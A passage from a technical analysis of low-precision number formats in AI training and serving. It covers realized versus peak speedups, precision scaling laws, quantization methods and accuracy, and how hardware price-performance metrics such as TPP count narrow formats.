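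The gap between peak and actual speedup is wider at four bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training in NVFP4 was about 20 per cent faster than in BF16, although NVFP4's peak speed is at least four times as high. The developers switched to BF16 after 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens. If the remaining tokens ran at ordinary BF16 speed, the whole run was about 1.14 times as fast as it would have been entirely in BF16.

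Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, investigates where the time goes. Hu trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Blackwell chips and approximates the time for one multiplication in FP4, including its preparation, as

time ≈ work that cannot overlap + max(multiplication, preparation)

Preparing four-bit inputs means finding the scale factors, rounding the numbers and arranging them in memory. Suppose this takes 5 milliseconds and the multiplication takes 10 in BF16. A fourfold speedup cuts the multiplication to 2.5 milliseconds, but the step still takes at least 5. NVFP4 has an extra delay because the software must find the largest value in the whole tensor before it can finish scaling any block, while MXFP4 needs only the largest value in each block of 32.

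Hu wrote code that prepares the inputs while the previous operation is still producing them, so it accesses memory less often. Training ran 1.47 times as fast as BF16 with NVIDIA's standard library in NVFP4, and 2.01 times as fast with Hu's fastest version, in MXFP4. Both used the same chip and the same number of bits.

These speedups reduce quality by different amounts, and the table below is an attempt to account for this. Its last column is a rough calculation using the conversion rate from Puro-2B, where a rise of about 0.0035 in the loss was equivalent to 2 per cent of the compute.

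| Run | Format | Peak gain over BF16 | Realized speedup | Rise in loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | FP8 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.0035 | 1.34 |
| Hu, standard library | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.47 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| Hu, standard library, last four blocks in BF16 | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.44 | 0.021 | 1.3 |
| Hu, own code | MXFP4 | 4 | 2.01 | 0.155 | 0.8 |
| Hu, own code with Hadamard transform | MXFP4 | 4 | 1.98 | 0.050 | 1.5 |
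| *Dory1.0-4B* | NVFP4 | at least 4 | about 1.2 | – | – |

By this calculation, the fastest recipe is worse than staying in BF16 because its loss is so much higher. Adding the Hadamard transform reduces speed by 2 per cent but makes the recipe the best of the four. Leaving the last four blocks in BF16 also improves the loss by enough to outweigh the slowdown.

The net figures for the four-bit runs could easily be wrong by a few tenths, because Hu ran each recipe once and the exchange rate comes from smaller models. The MXFP4 recipe with the Hadamard transform had a higher training loss than BF16 but a slightly lower loss on outside text, so its penalty may be too large. Hu's code also used larger batches on each chip than the BF16 baseline, and some of the code's memory savings might have sped up BF16 too. Still, every realized speedup except FP8's is at most about half the peak gain. FP8's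 speedup of 1.36 is about two thirds of its peak gain of 2.

### Scaling laws for precision

Luo and colleagues' figure of 98 per cent means that an FP8 operation buys slightly less learning than a BF16 one. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its training data, can express this more generally. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted such a law to 465 small language models that they trained in 3 to 16 bits:

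loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and P is the number of bits. A, B, E, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. With N in place of N_eff, the first line is the standard scaling law for language models. Lowering the precision reduces N_eff, the effective number of parameters, so the model behaves as if it were smaller. The cube is there because the weights, the activations and the attention cache each contribute a factor of the same form. In the detailed fit, each has its own γ and a small offset.

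Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of a run is proportional to the number of bits:

cost = (6/16) × N × D × P

At 16 bits this is the usual 6ND. The table applies their fitted constants, including the offsets.

| Bits | Effective parameters | Cost of the same run | Effective parameters per unit of cost, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 74% | 0.44 | 1.7 |
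| 4 | 19% | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The fit uses the same exponent for parameters and data, so the best precision is the one with the most effective parameters per unit of cost, which is 7 to 8 bits whatever the budget. Training in 16 bits spends money on bits that the model hardly needs, while a 4-bit model would have to be about five times as large to make up for the lower precision. When Kumar and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point formats at equal cost, the best results were also near 7 to 8 bits. If a developer has to fix the model's size in advance, the best precision rises slowly with the amount of training data.

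These numbers are an unreliable guide to current training runs. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass and mostly used integer formats. They simulated low precision on H100s, so they measured no speedups. They note that halving the number of bits usually makes training less than twice as fast. They also warn that their constants depend on the architecture and the data, and that the form of the law matters more.

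The law's constants also depend on the training method. Under the law, an 8-bit model's effective parameter count is 83 per cent of its actual count. Since parameters and data have the same exponent, this can be roughly compared with the 98 per cent of compute that Luo and colleagues measured with block factors. Hu's recipes all use four-bit elements on the same chip, but their losses range from 0.9 to 6.5 per cent above BF16. A better training method therefore raises the effective number of parameters at a given precision, which is a form of algorithmic progress.

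The later scaling law in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective number of parameters that levels off as the number of bits grows, and it includes the bits that the scale factors take up. Agrusa and colleagues describe a law from Quartet, an earlier four-bit study, in which rounding errors in the forward pass reduce the model's effective size and systematic errors in the gradients reduce how much it learns from each token. Kumar and colleagues had tried a similar formula with both effective parameters and effective data. It predicted held-out runs slightly better than the formula they chose, with an R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) of 0.84 against 0.82, but it needed an extra constant.

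Luo and colleagues estimate that reaching the same loss takes about 2 per cent more operations in FP8 than in BF16, so a developer who switches to FP8 appears slightly less efficient when efficiency is measured by operation count.

### How long adoption takes

New formats spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025 and identifies the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be the standard by around 2028. Epoch AI notes that each switch depended on hardware support.

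Epoch AI used a language model to extract number formats from technical reports and code, and a manual check of 194 models found only eight errors. Missing data is a bigger problem, because many leading developers have stopped publishing these details. The first training runs to use a new format also tend to be among the largest of their year, so the format's share of all training compute probably grows faster than its share of models.

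NVIDIA adopted four-bit training quickly. It published its training recipe a year after Blackwell came out and was using it for its largest models by 2026. Other developers may take longer, because they don't design the chips or write the standard library.

The delay between hardware support and adoption affects when a joint gain appears. The H100 introduced native FP8 support in 2022, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, in BF16. A hardware trend based on peak FP8 speed would record a doubling in 2022. A developer who bought H100s that year but trained in BF16 until 2025 got none of that gain before switching to FP8, and then got a speedup closer to 1.4x than 2x.

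## Quantized inference and the cost of serving

Low precision causes fewer problems when serving a model (running it to answer users' requests) than when training it. Many companies now train models in 8 or 16 bits and serve them with 4-bit weights. Some of the savings require chips with native support for the narrow format. The rest come from moving fewer bytes out of memory, so older chips benefit too.

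### Rounding weights to a few levels

A 4-bit integer can take only 16 values, so software has to choose which 16 real numbers they stand for. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, a study of quantized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, give the basic formula for b bits:

q = round((x − z) / s), where s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Here x is a weight and q is the integer that the software stores for it. The zero point z is the smallest weight in the group, and the scale s is the gap between neighbouring levels. To use the weight, the chip computes z + s × q.

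If five weights range from −0.62 to 0.88, four-bit quantization divides that range into 15 steps, so the scale is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.62 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Stored integer | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Recovered weight | −0.62 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05. Eight bits give 255 steps, which reduces the largest possible error to 0.003. As in FP8 training, software gives each small group of numbers its own scale so that an outlier affects only its own group. Kurtić and colleagues use groups of 128 for their 4-bit models.

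Simple rounding still works poorly for 4-bit weights, and for activations it loses accuracy even at 8 bits. Language models have a few activations up to 100 times larger than the average, and these stretch the scale so that all the others are rounded more coarsely. In 2022, LLM.int8() handled the large activations by computing the affected columns in 16 bits, which was inefficient. SmoothQuant, from the same year, divides the large activations by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by it. The product stays the same (100 × 0.02 = 10 × 0.2), but the activation stretches the scale less.

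GPTQ, also from 2022, improves the rounding of weights. After rounding one weight, it adjusts others to offset the error, using sample text to learn which inputs tend to occur together. If two inputs usually have similar values, lowering one weight slightly can make up for rounding the other up. AWQ, a later method, rescales the weights that multiply large activations so that rounding damages them less.

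One study reported that converting Llama 3.1 405B to INT8 lowered its scores on a set of difficult tests by 10 points compared with FP8. Kurtić and colleagues, who chose their settings and sample text more carefully, later measured a loss of 0.7 points. Both used INT8, so the improvement came entirely from more careful use of the method.

### What to quantize, and when

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in few bits and expands them to 16 bits just before each multiplication. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, it is called W4A16. This method shrinks the model but does not speed up the arithmetic.

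Weight-and-activation quantization, such as W8A8 or W4A4, rounds both inputs to each multiplication so that it runs in the narrow format, which is fast only with native hardware support. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026), a review of published measurements, reports that the widely used serving program vLLM does FP8 arithmetic on the H100's generation of chips. On the A100's generation, which has no FP8 circuits, vLLM uses the same FP8 model file only to save memory.

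Cache quantization stores the attention cache in fewer bits. The cache holds two vectors per layer for every earlier token, so that the model does not have to recompute them as it writes. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, which takes about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits. An 8,000-token conversation therefore takes 2.6 gigabytes, and an 8-bit cache would halve that. NVIDIA's instructions for serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, combine NVFP4 weights and activations with an FP8 cache.

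Engineers can do all of this after training, by converting a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the model instead trains with rounded weights and learns to compensate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company does this in the last stage of training. At each step the software rounds the main weights from their FP32 master copy to FP4, expands them to FP8 and runs the model. It then updates the master copy as if no rounding had taken place. NVIDIA's 4-bit training differs in that it uses 4-bit arithmetic for most of the run.

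The advantage of quantization-aware training grows as the number of bits falls. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) compares 2-bit versions of a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. The original model averages 65.1 per cent. GPTQ, which quantizes the model after training, reduces this to 38.0 per cent, barely above the 35 per cent expected from random guessing. ParetoQ, which trains the model with 2-bit weights, reaches 62.8 per cent.

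At four bits the difference is smaller. *Quartet* (2025) measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, for seven-billion-parameter models. Perplexity was 16.40 for a BF16 model, 17.77 for one trained in MXFP4 and 18.19 for one converted to MXFP4 after training.

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

A model uses every active weight once to generate a token. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, so a chip running it in BF16 reads 140 gigabytes from memory per token and does about 140 billion operations, two per weight. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and its peak FP16 speed, the reading takes 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14. The work is therefore memory-bound, and the arithmetic circuits are idle almost all the time. Halving the bytes read halves the time per token, whatever format the chip computes in.

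Dividing the memory bandwidth by the size of the weights gives an upper bound on speed for a single conversation. The table compares this bound with speeds calculated from Kurtić and colleagues' measurements, in which the model completed code by writing 1,024 tokens after a short prompt.

| Weights | Size | H100s needed | Upper bound, tokens per second | Measured, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
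| BF16 | 140 GB | 2 | 48 | 33 |
| FP8 | 70 GB | 1 | 48 | 31 |
| INT4 | 35 GB | 1 | 96 | 36 |

The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the BF16 model needs two chips, which each read half of the weights at the same time. The FP8 model fits on one chip and runs at about the same speed. The INT4 model reaches only 37 per cent of its bound. Kadvani and colleagues explain that some of the work, such as expanding the weights to 16 bits and reading the cache, does not shrink with the weights.

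Serving companies usually process many requests in a batch, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. With 100 requests, the chip does 200 operations for each weight it reads instead of two. Once the batch is large enough, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and the work becomes compute-bound.

The next table applies the same two limits to batches. It gives the maximum tokens per second per H100 for a 70-billion-parameter model, counting only weight reads and arithmetic.

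| Requests in the batch | BF16 | FP8 weights and arithmetic | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 7,100 |
| 300 | 7,100 | 14,100 | 7,100 |

FP8 doubles the speed at every batch size, because it halves both the bytes and the time for arithmetic. 4-bit weights give a fourfold speedup at the smallest batch sizes, but the gain disappears by about 300 requests per batch, because the chip is then doing 16-bit arithmetic as fast as it can. Long conversations require smaller batches, since the cache for 300 of them would not fit in one chip's memory.

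Reading a prompt is compute-bound even for a single user, because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 0.58 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt with one H100's worth of BF16 arithmetic. FP8 arithmetic cuts this minimum to 0.29 seconds, while 4-bit weights alone leave it at 0.58.

Published timings that Kadvani and colleagues collected for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters fit this account. On an H100, 4-bit weights made Gemma 3 12B 1.37 times as fast with one request, but only 1.02 times as fast with 256. On an A100, 4-bit weights made Qwen2.5-14B 2.12 times as fast on a very short prompt and 1.64 times as fast on one of 30,720 tokens. On the H20, a chip of the H100's generation, FP8 and 4-bit weights both doubled the speed of Qwen3-14B on a very short prompt. On the long prompt, FP8 was 1.68 times as fast as BF16, and 4-bit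 weights were 1.42 times as fast.

### Measured savings by chip

Kurtić and colleagues used vLLM to run three sizes of Llama 3.1 on three kinds of chip. One of the chips, the A6000, is a workstation card from the A100's generation. They used seven tasks, including code completion, chat and summarization, and took hourly prices from the cloud company Lambda Labs. The table gives average gains over BF16.

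| Parameters (billions) | Chip | 8-bit format | Fall in cost, one request at a time: 8-bit | 4-bit weights | Gain in throughput, many requests: 8-bit | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A6000 | INT8 | 1.54 | 2.39 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 70 | A6000 | INT8 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| 70 | A100 | INT8 | 1.81 | 2.67 | 1.87 | 1.64 |
| 70 | H100 | FP8 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 1.55 |
| 405 | A100 | INT8 | 3.27 | 6.38 | 2.53 | 2.21 |
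| 405 | H100 | FP8 | 3.17 | 5.15 | 3.04 | 3.09 |

With one request at a time, 4-bit weights are cheapest on every chip. With many requests, 8-bit weights and activations usually do better, and the two are nearly tied in two of the six cases.

The A100 dates from 2020 and GPTQ from 2022, so the 2.67-fold saving from 4-bit weights on the A100 came from a new method running on a chip that companies already owned. The H100's gain with many requests, however, relies on FP8 circuits that the A100 does not have.

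Much of the saving comes from using fewer chips. For code completion with the 70-billion-parameter model, the FP8 version on one H100 took 32.8 seconds and the BF16 version on two took 31.3. The speed hardly changed, but one H100 costs $3.29 an hour and two cost $6.38, so a dollar bought 33 completions instead of 18. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes that a model on one chip avoids communication between chips, which can raise throughput more than the quantization itself does. For the 405-billion-parameter model, BF16 needed 16 chips and INT4 needed four.

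Memory savings also explain how FP8 tripled throughput on the H100 for the largest model, although the chip's peak speed in FP8 is only twice that in FP16. In this test, Kurtić and colleagues ran every format on 16 chips, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The BF16 weights take up 810 gigabytes and the FP8 weights 405, so the FP8 version has almost twice as much space left for caches and can handle more requests at once.

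The gains are larger on Blackwell chips because they have native 4-bit arithmetic. *ReQAT* (2026) reports that NVFP4 raised throughput by up to 3.13 times over BF16 on the B200 and 3.93 times on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. It attributes the gain partly to larger batches, which the smaller weights and cache make possible, and partly to faster arithmetic.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that NVFP4 was 1.58 times as fast as BF16 and 31 per cent faster than 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The smaller weights therefore account for a speedup of roughly 1.2 times, and quantizing the activations as well gives a further speedup of about 1.3 times. NVFP4 also used 41 per cent less energy per token than BF16.

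The largest reported gain comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for a model served on B300 (Blackwell Ultra) chips. At 50 tokens per second per user, NVFP4 on four chips delivered 6.0 times the throughput per chip of BF16 on eight, and FP8 on four chips delivered 1.6 times. The sixfold gain overstates the effect of the format, because moving from eight chips to four raised NVFP4's throughput per chip by about 43 per cent. On eight chips, NVFP4 would have delivered about 4.2 times the throughput of BF16.

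These results are closer to the peak gain than those from training. Blackwell Ultra's peak speed is six times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16, and the 4.2-fold gain in serving is 70 per cent of that, compared with at most about half in the 4-bit training runs. Serving gains more because using fewer bits also frees memory for more users, and the weights need rounding only once. Prompt processing shows the effect of arithmetic more directly. *Quartet* measured a speedup of at most 1.41 from FP8 to MXFP4 on an RTX 5090, where the peak speed doubles.

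### Accuracy losses

Cheaper tokens are a clear gain only if the model stays as good. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations and found FP8 essentially lossless, while their INT8 models lost 1 to 3 per cent on average. On a set of seven standard tests, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 84.4 in BF16, 84.2 in FP8 and 84.0 with 4-bit weights. On a harder set, it scored 41.7, 41.7 and 40.6 in the same order.

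Small models lose more accuracy to quantization than large ones. In the same study, 4-bit weights preserved 98.3 per cent of a 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores and 93.5 per cent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that NVFP4 lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points for a 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the mean change across 22 tests was +0.03 points for FP8 and −0.45 for NVFP4.

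Most published accuracy losses from quantization are too small to measure reliably. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Kadvani and colleagues put this at about 3.9 points for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B scored 6.1 points higher on HumanEval than the 16-bit original, but that is a difference of ten problems and almost certainly luck. On the full MMLU test, which has 14,042 questions, 4-bit weights lowered scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

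Losses in mathematics can be larger. Two of the 4-bit models that Kadvani and colleagues list lost about 4 points, or more than three standard errors, on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics questions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in an NVFP4 version of Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU. With only 200 questions per task, this result is weak evidence alone, but it supports the advice that one knowledge test is not enough to approve a 4-bit model.

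### Models released in about four bits

Since 2025 several developers have made a 4-bit version the official model. OpenAI used MXFP4 weights in the last stage of training its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the format takes 4.25 bits per parameter, including the shared scale factors. Only the experts of these mixture-of-experts models are in MXFP4, but they hold over 90 per cent of the parameters. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. In BF16 it would take 234 gigabytes and need at least three chips.

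Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in November 2025. According to its announcement on the Kimi website, models that reason at length often lose a lot of performance when quantized because they generate so many tokens. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training with INT4 weights for the experts, and reports roughly twice the generation speed. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the model's size as about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for the earlier K2 Instruct in FP8.

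Moonshot's announcement does not name the baseline for the doubled speed. If it is FP8, INT4 weights take half as many bytes, which allows about a twofold speedup when memory bandwidth is the limit. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide to running the model, attributes the doubling to "low-latency mode", where batches are small and memory bandwidth matters most. With large batches, INT4 weights would probably help much less.

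DeepSeek did the same with its V4 models in 2026. The model card lists the base version of V4-Flash in FP8 and the finished version in a mixture of FP4 and FP8. Converting FP4 to FP8 loses nothing, because FP8's extra exponent bits can hold the scale factors of the FP4 blocks. A chip with FP8 circuits but no 4-bit ones can therefore run the model with exactly the same weights, though it saves only memory.

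A model that exists only in four bits has no 16-bit version to compare with. Kadvani and colleagues found no BF16 timing for gpt-oss-20b, and a BF16 copy would hold the same values and so have the same accuracy. The cost of adapting such a model to the format is part of its training budget, and an outsider cannot tell how much cheaper or better the format makes the model.

Some models may work well with weights below four bits. *GSQ* (2026) describes reducing most of the expert weights in Moonshot's later K2.5, a natively 4-bit model, to two bits. The reduced model scored close to the original on one mathematics test, higher on another and on a coding test, and lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. However, four bits is the narrowest format for which NVIDIA lists a peak speed, so for now a 2-bit model would save only memory and bandwidth.

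### How much quantization can explain

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. It attributes a factor of 23 to "model improvements" and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines.

Elsworth and colleagues give quantization no factor of its own. They list it under "Efficient algorithms & quantization" among the likely causes of the gains, and cite a method for training models in narrow formats. They list Google's own chips, called TPUs, separately under "Custom-built hardware", and note that Google designs its models and chips together. But 23 × 1.4 is already 32, which leaves almost nothing for new hardware. If Google moved prompts to TPUs that compute faster in a narrow format, the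 gain is probably included in the 23 and so counts as a model improvement.

The factor of 33 also includes the effect of changes to the product. Google ranks its models by energy per prompt and takes the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt, so routing more users to a small model can cut the median sharply. *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, an outside commentary by Mytton, notes that Google does not say which models these were. Mytton assumes that newer ones account for much of the gain. According to Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint*, the responses also improved over the year.

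Quantization can explain only a limited part of a fall this large. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the bytes fourfold, and the measured savings range from almost nothing to about sixfold. The table shows the share of a total fall in cost that a twofold or fourfold gain from quantization would explain, on a logarithmic scale.

| Total fall in cost | Share from a twofold gain | Share from a fourfold gain |
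|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 33 (Gemini's energy per prompt) | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 15% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% |

Even the 40 per cent for Gemini is an upper estimate, since it assumes that Google went from 16 bits to 4 within that year and got the full fourfold gain. Elsworth and colleagues do not report which number formats Google used. If Google was already serving its models in 8 bits in 2024, the twofold column gives the better estimate.

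The move from 16 bits to 4 can also happen only once. Spread over three years, a fourfold gain adds a factor of about 1.6 a year and then stops. A further step to 2 bits would at most halve the bytes again. Extrapolating a trend fitted to the years when providers were switching to 4-bit models will therefore overestimate future savings, unless other sources of savings speed up. This affects price-based estimates of algorithmic progress, which track the price of reaching a fixed test score and include quantization without listing it separately.

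Prices vary for many reasons besides the number format. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies sell access to the same open model, and found that prices for a single model differed by up to thirtyfold. No format could produce a gap that large, so most of it must reflect other differences, such as hardware, speed, batch size and profit margins.

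### One model at several precisions

The companies on OpenRouter also serve the same model in different formats. Some declare BF16, others FP8, FP4 or INT4, and some declare nothing. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government website for comparing language models, warns that some providers may use eight bits or fewer without clearly saying so. The cheapest version of a model may therefore be slightly worse.

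A quantized model can have similar test scores to the original and still answer differently. Kurtić and colleagues gave the same prompts to original and quantized Llama models and compared the answers. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.7 for the two larger models and 0.62 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The meaning was almost the same, with similarity scores of about 0.95.

These differences are large enough for customers to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a customer can tell a 4-bit version of a model from a 16-bit one by its outputs, for example by asking for random sequences. It found that customers can do so with the right questions, and more easily for larger models. Two runs of the same 16-bit model showed no such difference.

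Parikh sent 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", to 96 OpenRouter endpoints, each a particular company's version of a model. From the answers, Parikh identified 92 endpoints as serving the model they advertised. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was serving Google's Gemma 4. In a stricter test, 22 of the 96 endpoints gave answers significantly different from those of other companies serving the same model. An earlier study that Parikh cites found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints gave answers significantly different from those of Meta's own weights.

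Quantization does not explain all of this. Parikh found that some providers had switched off the model's reasoning and others had added hidden text to the customer's prompt. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists precision, context length, safety filters and delays among the ways hosted versions of one model differ, and concludes that the model's name is not enough to identify the service.

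This complicates any price series based on model names. If a provider switches from FP8 to FP4 and cuts its price by 30 per cent, the series shows the same model getting cheaper, although its score in mathematics may have dropped by a few points. To count the change as progress at a fixed level of performance, an analyst would have to test the model in the format customers receive. Moonshot made this easier for K2 Thinking by running all the model's published benchmarks in INT4.

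## How hardware price-performance trends treat precision

To measure how fast chips get cheaper, an analyst has to choose what counts as one unit of computing. Chip speeds have grown at very different rates in different number formats, so depending on the unit, a price-performance trend can include all, part or none of the gain from lower precision.

### One pair of chips in four units

The simplest unit is FP32 operations per dollar, because almost every chip's specification sheet lists an FP32 speed. FP16 operations per dollar is closer to how developers train models. A third unit counts operations per dollar in each chip's fastest format. The fourth, bit-operations per dollar, multiplies the speed by the bit width of the format, so an operation on wider numbers counts for more.

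The table applies all four to NVIDIA's H100 and GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) chips. It lists dense peak speeds from NVIDIA's specifications, in trillions of operations per second.

| Unit | H100 | GB300 | Ratio | Ratio per dollar, 2025 prices | Growth per dollar per year since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 operations | 67 | 80 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −3% |
| FP16 operations | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 27% |
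| Bit-operations | 15,840 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 48% |
| Operations in the fastest format | 1,979 (FP8) | 15,000 (NVFP4) | 7.6 | 4.7 | 90% |

The prices come from Epoch AI, which puts an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and calculates that a GB300 delivers 2.33 times as many bit-operations per dollar, implying a GB300 price of about $42,000. The last column compares an H100 at its early 2023 price, about $32,500 in 2025 dollars, with a GB300 bought at the end of 2025, and spreads the change over those 2.75 years.

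The chips and prices are the same in every row, so the gap between −3 and 90 per cent a year comes entirely from the unit of performance. Measured in FP32, the GB300 is worse value than the chip it replaced.

The GB300 is three times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8. A trend measured in FP16 operations leaves out this factor of 3, while one measured in each chip's fastest format includes all of it. A trend measured in bit-operations includes a factor of 1.5, half of the speedup, because an NVFP4 number has half as many bits as an FP8 number.

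The choice mattered much less one generation earlier. From the A100 to the H100, speed rose 3.4-fold in FP32 and 3.2-fold in FP16, INT8 and bit-operations. In the fastest format it rose only 1.6-fold, because the A100 had a four-bit integer mode that NVIDIA left out of the H100. So measuring speed in the fastest format doesn't always show the largest gain, and it can give a lot of weight to a format that few developers use.

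### Total Processing Performance

Bit-operations have an official version called Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which comes from US export controls. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace its history. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, restricted exports to China of chips that reached both 4,800 on this measure and a set speed for exchanging data with other chips. Later rules gave the measure its name. The formula is

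TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. The TPP formula multiplies this by 2 because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. An H100 does 495 trillion per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. In INT8 it does twice as many on numbers half as wide, so its TPP is the same apart from rounding. The rules ignore sparsity and use a chip's highest TPP across formats.

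This table gives the product of peak speed and bit width for each format, calculated from the peak speeds given earlier.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 496 | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,832 | – |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

For the A100, H100 and GB200, each chip's TPP is the same in every format it supports. Moving from FP16 to FP8 on an H100 doubles the peak speed but doesn't change the chip's TPP. For these three chips, a trend in bit-operations is therefore the FP16 trend multiplied by 16.

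The GB300 and Rubin have extra circuits for narrow formats, so this no longer works. From the GB200 to the GB300, TPP rises by half, although the two chips are equally fast in FP16 and FP8. From the GB300 to Rubin, TPP rises 2.3-fold, while FP16 speed rises 1.6-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues get a slightly lower figure for Blackwell Ultra because they use the B300, the version for standard servers. The B300 does 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8. Its TPP is 3.54 times that of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

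### What a narrower operation is worth

Each unit implies a weight for operations in narrow formats. The fastest-format unit counts a four-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. TPP counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one and an eight-bit operation as half. A trend in FP16 leaves out speeds in narrower formats.

Experiments suggest that none of these rules is right for training. Luo and colleagues measured an FP8 operation as worth 98 per cent of a BF16 one. Under Kumar and colleagues' scaling law, an 8-bit model keeps 84 per cent of the effective parameters of a 16-bit model, and a 4-bit model keeps 19 per cent. TPP undervalues 8-bit operations by either estimate. It slightly overvalues 4-bit operations under Kumar and colleagues' law, but newer 4-bit recipes lose much less quality than the law predicts, so TPP's weight of a quarter is probably too low for them as well.

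For example, suppose a developer switches from training in FP16 on A100s to training in FP8 on H100s. Peak speed per chip rises 6.3-fold, from 312 to 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the useful gain is 6.2-fold at Luo and colleagues' exchange rate. TPP rises only 3.2-fold. An analyst who multiplies the TPP trend by the trend in algorithmic progress will miss the remaining factor of about 2 unless algorithmic progress includes it.

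The true exchange rate between precisions also rises as training methods improve, even if the chips stay the same, so a unit that tracked it would no longer measure hardware alone. TPP avoids this by using a fixed rate. That rate has a physical basis, since the energy and bandwidth needed to move numbers grow in proportion to their bits, but it reflects these hardware requirements better than the benefits to users.

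### Trends in FP32 and FP16

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published one of the best-known estimates in a 2022 study for Epoch AI. They combined two data sets into a list of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted an exponential trend to FP32 speed per dollar. The fitted doubling time was 2.46 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or about 33 per cent growth a year. It was 2.07 years for the 26 processors that researchers had used in milestone machine learning models, and 2.95 years for the processors with the best FP32 speed per dollar at each date.

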